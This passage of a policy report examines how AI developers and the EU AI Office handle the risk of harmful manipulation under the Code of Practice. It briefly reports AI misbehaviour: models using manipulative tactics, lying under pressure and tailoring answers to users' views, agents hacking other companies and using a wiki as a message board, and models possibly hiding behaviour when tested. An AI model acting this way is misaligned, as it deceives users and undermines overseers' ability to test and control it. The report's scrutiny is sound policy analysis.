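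OpenAI's threat reports also cover only the operations it caught. If clumsy operators get caught more often than skilled ones, the reports will make influence operations look less effective than they are. OpenAI's finding that most of the operations it caught reached few people is therefore weak evidence about the ones it missed.

Private persuasion is even harder to find. Influence operations leave traces, such as many accounts run from the same place or the same comment reworded twenty times. Someone who uses a model to deceive one official may need only a single account and a few ordinary-looking requests. If a chatbot steers its users' opinions, there is no operator to catch. OpenAI could look for this in its conversation records, but its investigators would first need to know what the manipulation looks like, which they can learn from tests.

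A developer also sees only what happens on its own services. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a propagandist who moved between models. OpenAI had stopped one of this actor's operations in 2024, and Anthropic later stopped another. OpenAI connected the two only because Anthropic had published a detailed report, which a smaller developer might not have done.

OpenAI has released open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B. People can download such models and run them on their own computers, so the developer has no accounts to ban or conversations to search. It can still learn about misuse from journalists or social networks, but it can't withdraw copies that people already have. Its last real chance to limit the damage is when it decides whether to release the model, and it can base that decision only on evidence from before the release.

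The Code requires both monitoring and testing. Monitoring is probably the better way to find organised campaigns and learn how many people they reach, but it is a poor replacement for tests when deciding whether to release a model or checking whether it manipulates people in private.

### The published framework beside the Code

OpenAI's published text seems to fall short of the Code in two places. First, it estimates probability and severity, as Measure 3.4 requires, only for the other three risks. This would be the easier gap to close, because an estimate in words is enough. From its threat reports alone, OpenAI could say that influence operations using its models are very likely and that their impact so far has been mostly limited, and then explain how uncertain it is about the operations it hasn't found.

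OpenAI's published framework also lacks the measurable tier for harmful manipulation that Measure 4.1 requires. Monitoring can't replace that tier, because manipulation is a specified risk under the Code. Without it, readers can't tell from the framework which extra safeguards OpenAI would add if its models became much more manipulative.

OpenAI's abandoned 2023 scale came closer to what Measure 4.1 requires. It described capabilities, it had levels above those of the models OpenAI was releasing, and the company had run experiments to decide where GPT-4o belonged on it. The upper levels were too vague to measure, but OpenAI could have improved them, for example by replacing the "country-wide change agent" with a fixed margin by which a model must be more persuasive than professional campaigners.

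However, the AI Office holds an unredacted version of the Framework, which may well contain more than the public summary. The Code requires OpenAI to forecast when its models will exceed their current tiers for all four risks, and the public version has no such forecasts. Either OpenAI left them out of the summary, as the Code allows, or its Framework falls short of the Code on all four risks, not just manipulation. OpenAI could also have left a manipulation tier out of the summary.

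The missing estimate of probability and severity is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI described a practice, as of May 2026, of estimating them for only three of the four risks. Unless that practice has since changed, the AI Office's copy is unlikely to contain the fourth estimate.

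## How have Google, Anthropic and other developers interpreted the requirement?

Unlike OpenAI, Google has published a threshold for harmful manipulation and reported test results against it. Anthropic covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, but its voluntary safety policy sets no threshold for it. xAI tests for manipulation with a word game between two AI models.

### Google's threshold

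Google added the threshold on 22 September 2025 in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A company representative told Axios about new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

The threshold is a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. There is only one such level for manipulation, and Google kept its wording when it revised the framework in April 2026. In that version, 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets four conditions for reaching the level:

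- The model can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour.
- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts".
- The change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model.
- The likely result is additional harm on a severe scale.

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if last year's models could have done the same damage. Google considers other companies' models only later, when deciding whether a model that has reached the level is safe enough to release.

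Google gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe", and its framework doesn't name the high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says only that the company focused on areas where its own experts thought severe harm was least remote. Those areas may include public policy, finance and health, which were the subjects of the later studies.

Google labels the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new, and it warns that the level may change substantially. OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", but Google has defined a level and tests its models against it.

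The emphasis on severe harm comes from earlier research by El-Sayed and colleagues, which distinguishes "process harm" from "outcome harm". Process harm occurs when a model bypasses someone's reasoning, regardless of the result, while outcome harm is the resulting damage, such as lost money, an injury or a weakened democracy. Google's framework covers only outcome harms. If a chatbot tricked a million people into opening savings accounts that suited them, it would have harmed their autonomy but wouldn't have reached Google's level. The Code's word "distortion" is closer to process harm, although a distortion must also have a significant impact to count as a systemic risk.

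### What the threshold leaves out

Google's threshold is narrower than the Code because the condition about interactions limits it to influence on people who talk with the model. Google DeepMind (2026) confirmed this reading in March, when it described the level as tracking changes in "direct human-AI interactions". The Code covers manipulation that a model enables, even if the victims never use the model.

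The threshold therefore excludes much of what propagandists do with AI, such as writing fake comments or forging documents, because the people they deceive never talk with the model. Google describes the wider risk area as the misuse of manipulative capabilities in ways that could cause large-scale harm. It could assess these uses under that description, but it has no threshold for how well a model performs them.

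Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which assumes that a person is directing the model. A chatbot that gradually shifted its users' political views without being instructed to would not fit this category well. Google's separate levels for misaligned models concern whether a model could undermine human control or accelerate AI research, so they don't cover such a case. The Code, by contrast, lists a model's own tendency to manipulate as a source of risk.

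The threshold mentions neither large populations nor high-stakes decision-makers. This difference may matter less, since harm on a severe scale will usually involve one or the other.

### Alert thresholds

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level to catch models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If the model is still far from the level, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead.

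That last option is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but outsiders cannot judge that without the numbers. Google has already recalibrated the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the old threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the new one, even though it beat Deep Think on one set of biology questions and did about as well on another. Google says its updated method reflects real-world harm better, and it may be right. Neither the framework nor the Gemini 3 Pro report gives the value of the manipulation threshold, so outsiders could not detect a similar change to it.

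The timing of Google's assessments could be a bigger problem. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough capability to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. To decide, Google looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run quick automated tests.

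General benchmarks are poor predictors of persuasiveness. If an update left Gemini's mathematics and coding scores unchanged but increased its persuasiveness as much as the 2025 updates increased GPT-4o's, Google's first check might not trigger a new experiment with people.

### Security and safeguards

For each level, Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, to recommend how well a developer should protect the model's weights from theft. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+" for manipulation, which is RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. Examples include background checks on staff, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier versions recommended the ordinary second level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the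 research organisation GovAI.

Google doesn't set a higher security level because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It concludes that security measures that would substantially hinder innovation aren't justified. The framework doesn't list these defences, but they presumably include journalists who expose manipulation campaigns and platforms that remove fake accounts.

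This argument works better for a campaign aimed at the public than for the deception of one official, which can be quick and hard to reverse. Slow harm is also less reassuring if a model's weights are stolen. Google itself points out that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back while society develops defences.

Google recommends the same security level for models that help with manipulation as for those that help with weapons or cyber-attacks, so in practice it doesn't put manipulation below the other forms of misuse. It reserves the third and fourth levels for models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research.

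In version 3.1, Google introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It set one for weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. A lower threshold would suit manipulation well because many of its plausible harms are moderate. For example, a campaign that moved a regional election by one percentage point might cause significant but not severe harm. Google says it may add more of these thresholds as its analysis of the risks develops.

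The absence matters because, when Google decides whether it can release a model, it deems a risk acceptable if the model has reached neither kind of threshold for that risk. A model just below the manipulation level would pass, although Google says it also applies safeguards before models reach its thresholds and has other policies for less severe risks.

If a model reached the level, Google would need a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The safeguards could include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and checking users' identities. Google would also consider how widely it planned to release the model. It is sensible to consider reach at this stage, because a persuasive model is much less dangerous when used by a hundred testers than when built into a search engine.

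Google would also consider what other companies had already released. If a competitor's model is just as manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing another one may add little risk. But two competitors could each cite the other's model as a reason to release their own. For manipulation, the comparison also has to include audience size. A little-used open model may match Gemini's ability to persuade, but putting that ability into products with many more users would still add a good deal of risk.

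### Results for Gemini

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation before releasing it in November 2025. The main experiment used much the same method as the nine later studies and had 610 participants in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards.

Google DeepMind reported three main results:

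- Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both more effective than the flashcards on most measures.
- There was no statistically significant difference in effectiveness between the two models.
- Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with orders to persuade and when its only task was to help a user reach a decision.

Google concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level and was not near the alert threshold. It based this conclusion mainly on effectiveness because it classes manipulation as misuse.

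The finding of no difference between the models is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each model talked with 421 people and about half of them changed their minds. The smallest difference that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / 421) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The new model could have persuaded an extra 5% of participants without Google noticing. Several such gains in a row would add up to a large one, even if no model was significantly better than the one before. Comparing every model with the same flashcards helps Google notice this, because the total gain would eventually show.

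The flashcards are also the more relevant comparison under Google's own definition, which concerns harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Gemini 3 Pro has a measurable advantage over them, which Google judges too small to matter. Google may well be right, but readers can't check this without the alert threshold. The size of any advantage also depends on how good the flashcards are, as the larger studies of the same model later showed.

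The report's cyber-attack section is easier to judge than its manipulation section, from which readers learn only that the model isn't close to causing harm. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but it solved none of 13 more realistic ones from start to finish. Readers can see from these results how close the model is to causing harm and what it still can't do.

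Google may also have underestimated what a determined propagandist could get from the model. The report describes instructions and a list of tactics, but doesn't mention training the model further for persuasion or picking the best of many drafts. The Code's rules on elicitation call for methods like these last two when a scenario involves a well-resourced propagandist.

The increase in manipulative tactics deserves more attention than it gets under a misuse threshold. Google measured it partly with simulated users, who tend to draw out more manipulation than real people do. But that should affect both models, so it doesn't obviously explain why the newer one used more of these tactics. Google found no sign that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and it promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and look for further safeguards. Under the Code, a growing tendency to manipulate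 people who only asked for help would be relevant even if the manipulation rarely worked.

Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Using their own classifier, they found a low overall rate of "overtly harmful" responses, but Google doesn't give the rate. This is hard to reconcile with Kowal and colleagues' finding that the same model tried to persuade people on almost all of the most harmful topics. Both results could be accurate, because the prompts were different and Kowal and colleagues' test was very sensitive to its settings. Publishing the rate and some sample prompts would make it easier to tell whether they are.

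Google has released several models since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) appeared in February, and Google's *Model cards* page lists an entry for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. The findings for Gemini 3 Pro don't automatically apply to these newer models. Google publishes detailed findings in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards, but in July 2026 the only safety report on Google DeepMind's framework page was for Gemini 3 Pro.

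### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. In December 2025 it added a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and "other regulatory requirements". Those other requirements probably include the Code, since Anthropic has signed it.

Anthropic probably added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework within seven months of announcing it. The announcement listed the risks as cyber offence, weapons, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The 23 July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a summary of the company's safety practices, has almost the same wording but adds harmful manipulation at the end. Anthropic may instead have left manipulation out of the announcement because the post was about California, whose law doesn't include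 it in the definition of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against each of these risks. If so, it has gone further than OpenAI, whose published framework has tiers only for the other three risks. The Hub lists the risks but doesn't describe the tiers, so it doesn't show whether the manipulation tier is measurable or how Anthropic tests for it.

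Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. In a footnote to an earlier version, from October 2024, Anthropic recognised the risk of highly persuasive models but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to include.

Anthropic does other work that bears on manipulation. The Hub mentions election integrity as a separate area of study, as well as research on political even-handedness and on how conversations with Claude affect people emotionally. Outside experts also probe Anthropic's models for violations of its usage policy, and its own testers check for deception and for assistance with fraud. This work could find many of the harms in the Code's entry. But testing whether Claude treats political parties fairly doesn't measure how well it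 could change voters' minds on someone's behalf.

Independent researchers have tested Claude's willingness to persuade as well as its ability. In tests by Kowal and colleagues in August 2025, Claude Opus 4 argued for controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time it was asked. Claude Opus 4.5 was later much more reluctant to do so on the most harmful topics. But reluctance doesn't make a model less persuasive, and a tier under the Code has to be based on the model's ability to persuade.

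### xAI's word game

xAI covers manipulation in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. It describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans", which people could use for large-scale disinformation or to damage society's ability to work out what is true. This resembles the first half of the Code's definition. It includes beliefs, which OpenAI left out, but it doesn't mention behaviour or high-stakes decision-makers. "Superhuman" also sets a high bar, since a propagandist could do plenty of damage with a model that was merely as good as a professional and worked for almost nothing.

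The only test is MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI used under its old persuasion category. In each game, Grok had 15 turns to win against a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before it answers. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, and the older Grok 4 won 13%. xAI doesn't report how many games it ran, so the drop could be due to chance.

From this, xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it does badly even at a very simple form of manipulation. xAI is assuming that a model must be good at MakeMeSay before it can be good at persuading people. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest otherwise, because Grok 4 changed more minds than a political advertisement despite winning only about one game in eight. Getting a chatbot to say a particular word requires a hidden plan and some cunning, while changing a person's opinion about immigration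 may only require a lot of relevant facts.

A low score could also mean that the model tends to avoid deception, even if it is capable of it. xAI says that it ran the test before adding safeguards, but it also penalises deception during training. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, down from 43% for Grok 4. That is better for users, but it makes scores on the game harder to interpret, because a model that tends not to lie may do badly at a game that depends on hiding its purpose. Someone who retrained the model to deceive might get a much higher score.

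Other results in the same document are relevant to manipulation, though xAI classifies them under loss of control. Grok 4.20 went along with users' persistent delusions in 2% of test scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1. But it gave substantially different answers to about a third of paired questions that differed only in what the user believed, about the same share as Grok 4. A model that changes its account of the world to suit each user's opinions can distort beliefs on a large scale, even if nobody intended it to.

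Grok 4.20 was also easier for businesses to misuse than Grok 4. When its standing instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of the agent scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributes this to the model following such instructions better. The scenarios weren't specifically about manipulation, but a company that wanted a dishonest campaign chatbot would also direct it through standing instructions.

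None of xAI's evidence on manipulation involves real people or takes account of the audience, although Grok is available on the social network X, where political arguments make up much of the content. xAI also tested only a single copy of the model for manipulation, while the product has a mode in which several copies work together. An experiment on a few hundred people, like Google's, would support the same conclusion much better.

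### Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Meta

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were all among the twelve developers with published safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from December 2025. All three companies first published their policies in February 2025, five months before the final Code, and chose risks that they considered potentially catastrophic:

- Microsoft's policy tracked weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.
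- Amazon's covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research.
- Meta's covered cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

None of them covered manipulation. This is weak evidence about whether Microsoft and Amazon now comply with the Code, because a signatory can keep an older voluntary policy unchanged and cover manipulation in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

Meta refused to sign the Code. It issued version 1.1 of its own policy on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code was published, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Meta has not committed to the Code's list of four risks or to a measurable tier for manipulation. But if it left manipulation out of its assessment under Article 55, it would have to defend that choice to the Commission without being able to rely on the Code.

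A developer that refuses to sign may still do as much about safety in general as one that signs. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta, which refused to sign, up from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers, although it has no published tier for manipulation. The index grades safety as a whole, so a company can rank well while neglecting one risk.

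The French developer Mistral has signed the whole Code, but METR's comparison of twelve developers did not include it. Mistral came last in the summer 2026 index, with another failing grade. It releases many of its models with open weights, which makes testing for manipulation before release especially important.

### One framework or two?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate compliance document, and both cover manipulation only in the compliance document. Google appears to use a single framework for both purposes. The GovAI post on version 3.1 tentatively welcomes this and calls the other two companies' use of separate documents unnecessary.

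There is a good case for keeping two documents. Anthropic says its voluntary policy should reflect what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. A company may believe that engineered pandemics deserve more of its attention than election propaganda, while accepting that European regulators want it to assess both. Adding every legal requirement to the voluntary policy could lengthen it without improving safety.

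Leaving a risk out of the voluntary thresholds also doesn't prove that a company neglects it. Anthropic's current thresholds don't include cyber-attacks either, but the company runs a programme to vet security professionals and restricts access to some of its most capable hacking tools.

A commitment may even be safer in the compliance document than in a voluntary policy. Anthropic can change its voluntary policy whenever it likes, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A commitment in a legally required framework is harder to drop quietly, which Anthropic gave as a reason for supporting California's law.

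On a more critical reading, the split shows which risks a company would stop assessing if nobody required it to. Anthropic's proposals for legislation support this reading. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for a law requiring frontier developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Cyber-attacks are on that list but not in the voluntary thresholds. Manipulation is in neither, so it is the only one of the Code's four risks that Anthropic seems to cover mainly because of regulation.

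The voluntary policy also brings more scrutiny. Under it, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, shares them with its board and has independent outsiders review them. These reports explain why the company thinks it can continue developing and releasing its models. For a risk outside the policy's thresholds, Anthropic might run a routine test and write a paragraph for the regulator, but not give outsiders a comparable argument to examine.

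The critical reading is even stronger for OpenAI, which had a persuasion category with defined levels and removed it. Anthropic never had one and seems to have added manipulation to an existing document. The two companies moved in opposite directions but ended up with the same division between their documents.

Neither reading changes the companies' obligations under the Code. The practical difference is whether a bad result for manipulation could delay a release. Google's framework describes how it could, since a model that reached the level for manipulation would need a safety case before release. OpenAI's published framework includes no manipulation result that would delay a release.

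### The four published approaches compared

The table covers the four developers whose public documents address manipulation in some detail. Anthropic's row relies on its July 2026 summary of the compliance framework.

| Developer | Does the definition match the Code? | Published measurable tier? | Published results? | In the voluntary policy too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Narrower: people who interact with the model, and severe harm only | One level in words, with no public figure | Yes, in most detail for Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, one framework appears to serve both purposes |
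| Anthropic | Same term, but the summary has no definition | Tiered system, but the summary doesn't describe the tiers | None in the summary | No |
| OpenAI | Narrower: behaviour only, with no mention of decision-makers | No | Reports on misuse, but no score against a current tier | No, removed in April 2025 |
| xAI | Partly: beliefs and mass disinformation, with no mention of decision-makers | None in the Grok 4.20 card | One game score for Grok 4.20 | The card places the test under xAI's general safety framework |

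## Who checks whether developers comply, and what has been enforced?

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had mostly asked questions, and no publicly reported request or investigation was specifically about manipulation.

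### The AI Office's powers

The powers come from four articles of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three as an escalating sequence.

| Article | Power | Possible use for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the test results behind a claim that the risk is acceptable |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Run a new persuasion experiment |
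| 93 | Request corrective measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose fines | Punish a company that never properly assessed the risk |

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 when a company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

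The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently and hear the company's side.

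A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that it can also be fined for giving misleading answers or denying the Commission access to a model. He adds that the Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue" with the company before issuing any order under Article 93. The company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

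The clause in Article 93 that lets the Commission make providers comply with Articles 53 and 54 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks such as manipulation. The Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can therefore fine a provider for a poor assessment of manipulation without testing the model, but it can't order better safeguards until somebody has tested it.

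The AI Office also enforces part of the Act's separate ban on manipulative AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it handles AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including a companion app that a start-up has built on someone else's model. OpenAI could therefore answer to the same office for how it assessed the risk of manipulation and for any manipulation by ChatGPT. The fine for manipulation could be larger, because the maximum for breaking the ban is 7% of turnover.

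Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but didn't delay these powers.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two strands of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Most of the requests went to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office, Cornelißen writes, and the Commission didn't disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

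Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Some of these questions may have concerned manipulation, since Article 55 requires providers to assess all systemic risks, but the published accounts don't mention manipulation. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

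Since then the Commission has focused on AI agents that got out of control. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A few days later Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

In October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the new rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

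The Commission later sent both companies further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. That last question has some bearing on manipulation, because a model that can tell when it's being tested might hide a tendency to manipulate people. The other questions are about cyber-attacks and loss of control.

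Manipulation has come up in more general ways, none of which required a particular company to do anything. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named manipulation among the risks that developers must address. The Signatory Taskforce has discussed how to write scenarios for manipulation. On 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, researchers and civil society, considered AI companions as a possible subject for its advice.

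The lack of enforcement action on manipulation doesn't show that developers are complying. People may never notice that they have been manipulated, whereas a company usually finds out when its servers are hacked, and complains. The Code's categories of serious incident also leave out election interference, so the AI Office could easily hear about many hacks before it hears about a covert manipulation campaign.

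### What breaking the Code means in law

Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures can no longer cite the Code as evidence on that issue. It must then show that it met its legal duty in some other way, as a company that never signed must do for every duty.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers suggest that a non-signatory could show that it complies by carrying out a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with those in the Code and explaining why the differences don't matter. The guidelines also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information. A signatory that departed from a single measure would presumably need a similar explanation for that measure.

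Signing the code can still affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments in a code of practice into account when it sets one. This should help a company that got one commitment wrong but kept the rest, though it's much less clear that it would help a company that signed and then did little.

Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision in the first year, before August 2026, as very cooperative, and takes the August requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to be prepared.

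### A developer with no measurable tier for manipulation

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code tests its models' persuasiveness on real people and looks for influence operations among its users, but its Framework has no measurable tier for manipulation. The developer has departed from Measure 4.1, but Article 55 doesn't mention tiers.

This developer has evidence about what its model can do and how people misuse it, and it can reasonably argue that a numerical threshold would add false precision. But it did not decide in advance what would stop the release. If the AI Office asks what test result would have delayed it, replying that the company's experts would have discussed the matter would be a poor answer, because they could have accepted any result. Even without a number, a written rule stating what evidence the experts had to consider and who could stop the release would be better.

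A developer that only monitors its users and bans propagandists' accounts would have more difficulty showing compliance, because Article 55 separately requires it to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods.

A developer that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, never committed to defining a tier, but it faces much the same question under Article 55. A signatory without a tier also has to explain why it hasn't done what it agreed to do. It should notice the gap in its yearly review of the Framework anyway.

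The Commission would probably start with a structured dialogue, because it could get the company to adopt a tier without proving a breach. The company might promise to do so within six months. If the Commission made that promise binding, it could punish a missed deadline much more easily than a vague framework.

The Commission could also fine the developer for misleading information if the developer told the AI Office that it had a measurable tier when it had only a paragraph about future work. That fine would not require anyone to settle how persuasive a model must be before it is dangerous.

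The published version of OpenAI's Framework has no tier for manipulation. All this would apply to OpenAI only if the full version it gave the AI Office also lacks one.

### Can the AI Office judge an assessment of manipulation?

The AI Office has two main sources of outside expertise: an official panel of scientists and a set of contractors.

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. It can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. It also advises on evaluation methods and on which models belong in the Act's upper category. The members' expertise includes testing models' capabilities, assessing risks and designing technical safeguards, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). Those skills are useful for assessing manipulation,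 but judging a persuasion experiment also requires knowing how opinions change and how to survey them.

The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. His work includes model testing and evaluation.

The contractors come from the AI Office's 2025 tender. The EU AI Act Newsletter lists six lots: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, sociotechnical risks and the evaluation of AI agents. The Commission wanted the contractors to help with monitoring, evaluations and corrective measures, so their work could be used directly in enforcement.

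The winners' own announcements cover part of the list:

- **Lot 1, weapons:** FAR.AI leads a consortium with SecureBio and SaferAI, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).
- **Lot 4, harmful manipulation:** FAR.AI is a subcontractor for red-teaming. Its announcement doesn't name the lead contractor.
- **Lot 5, sociotechnical risks:** Technopolis Group won this work with several collaborators. It had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

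The consultancy Capgemini will lead an EU consortium on AI safety and cyber risk, according to a November report (Woollacott, 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). The programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before developers release highly capable models, but its stated subject is cyber risk, not manipulation.

FAR.AI is a sensible choice for red-teaming on manipulation, because its researchers helped create the Attempt to Persuade Eval. But that test doesn't measure whether a model convinces anyone, so the AI Office will also need experiments with people.

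The AI Office should be able to afford to repeat some experiments when it doubts a developer's results. If the Commission had divided the tender's €9.08 million equally among the six lots, each would have received about €1.5 million. Paying the participants in a large persuasion experiment would take only a small part of that, although the contractors' time would cost far more than the participants.

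Time is a bigger constraint. FAR.AI expects its work on weapons to take three years from early 2026. If the manipulation lot runs to a similar schedule, developers will release many models before the AI Office has a full set of its own scenarios, thresholds and tests. Until then, it will have to judge each company's assessment largely by the ones that company chose.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined them. The letter is mainly about cyber-attacks and loss of control, but the point applies at least as well to manipulation. An inspector can check a claim about hacking by giving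 the model the same task again, but has to recruit several thousand new people to check a claim about persuasion.

Independent evaluators could do some of the checking, and the AI Office has been working out who should qualify. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The AI Office has also used the Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop to ask experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". The term usually means that outside evaluators work inside the company, where they can see more of the model and of how staff test it.

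### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't read companies' full Frameworks and Model Reports, and the Commission has revealed little about its own work. For example, Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's incident report arrived. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

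Under arrangements the European Commission announced in August, anyone can use a complaint tool to report suspected breaches by providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Employees have a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model have their own channel for complaints about its developer. The whistleblower tool may matter most for manipulation, because users can report that a chatbot pressured them, but only an insider is likely to know that a company left a worrying persuasion test out of its Model Report.

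The public may eventually learn more through the Digital Services Act than through the Code. Services designated under the Act, which now include ChatGPT, must publish reports on their risk assessments and yearly independent audits, though they can remove confidential details. OpenAI will therefore have to publish something about how ChatGPT's search function affects elections, even if it leaves this out of its summary under the Code.

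### Independent reviews

Several organisations have compared developers' practices with the Code or with one another. They mostly work from public documents, so they can tell that a published framework has no tier for manipulation, but not whether the AI Office's copy has one. Most of their reviews also predate the frameworks now in force.

| Review | Method | Current frameworks it predates |
|---|---|---|
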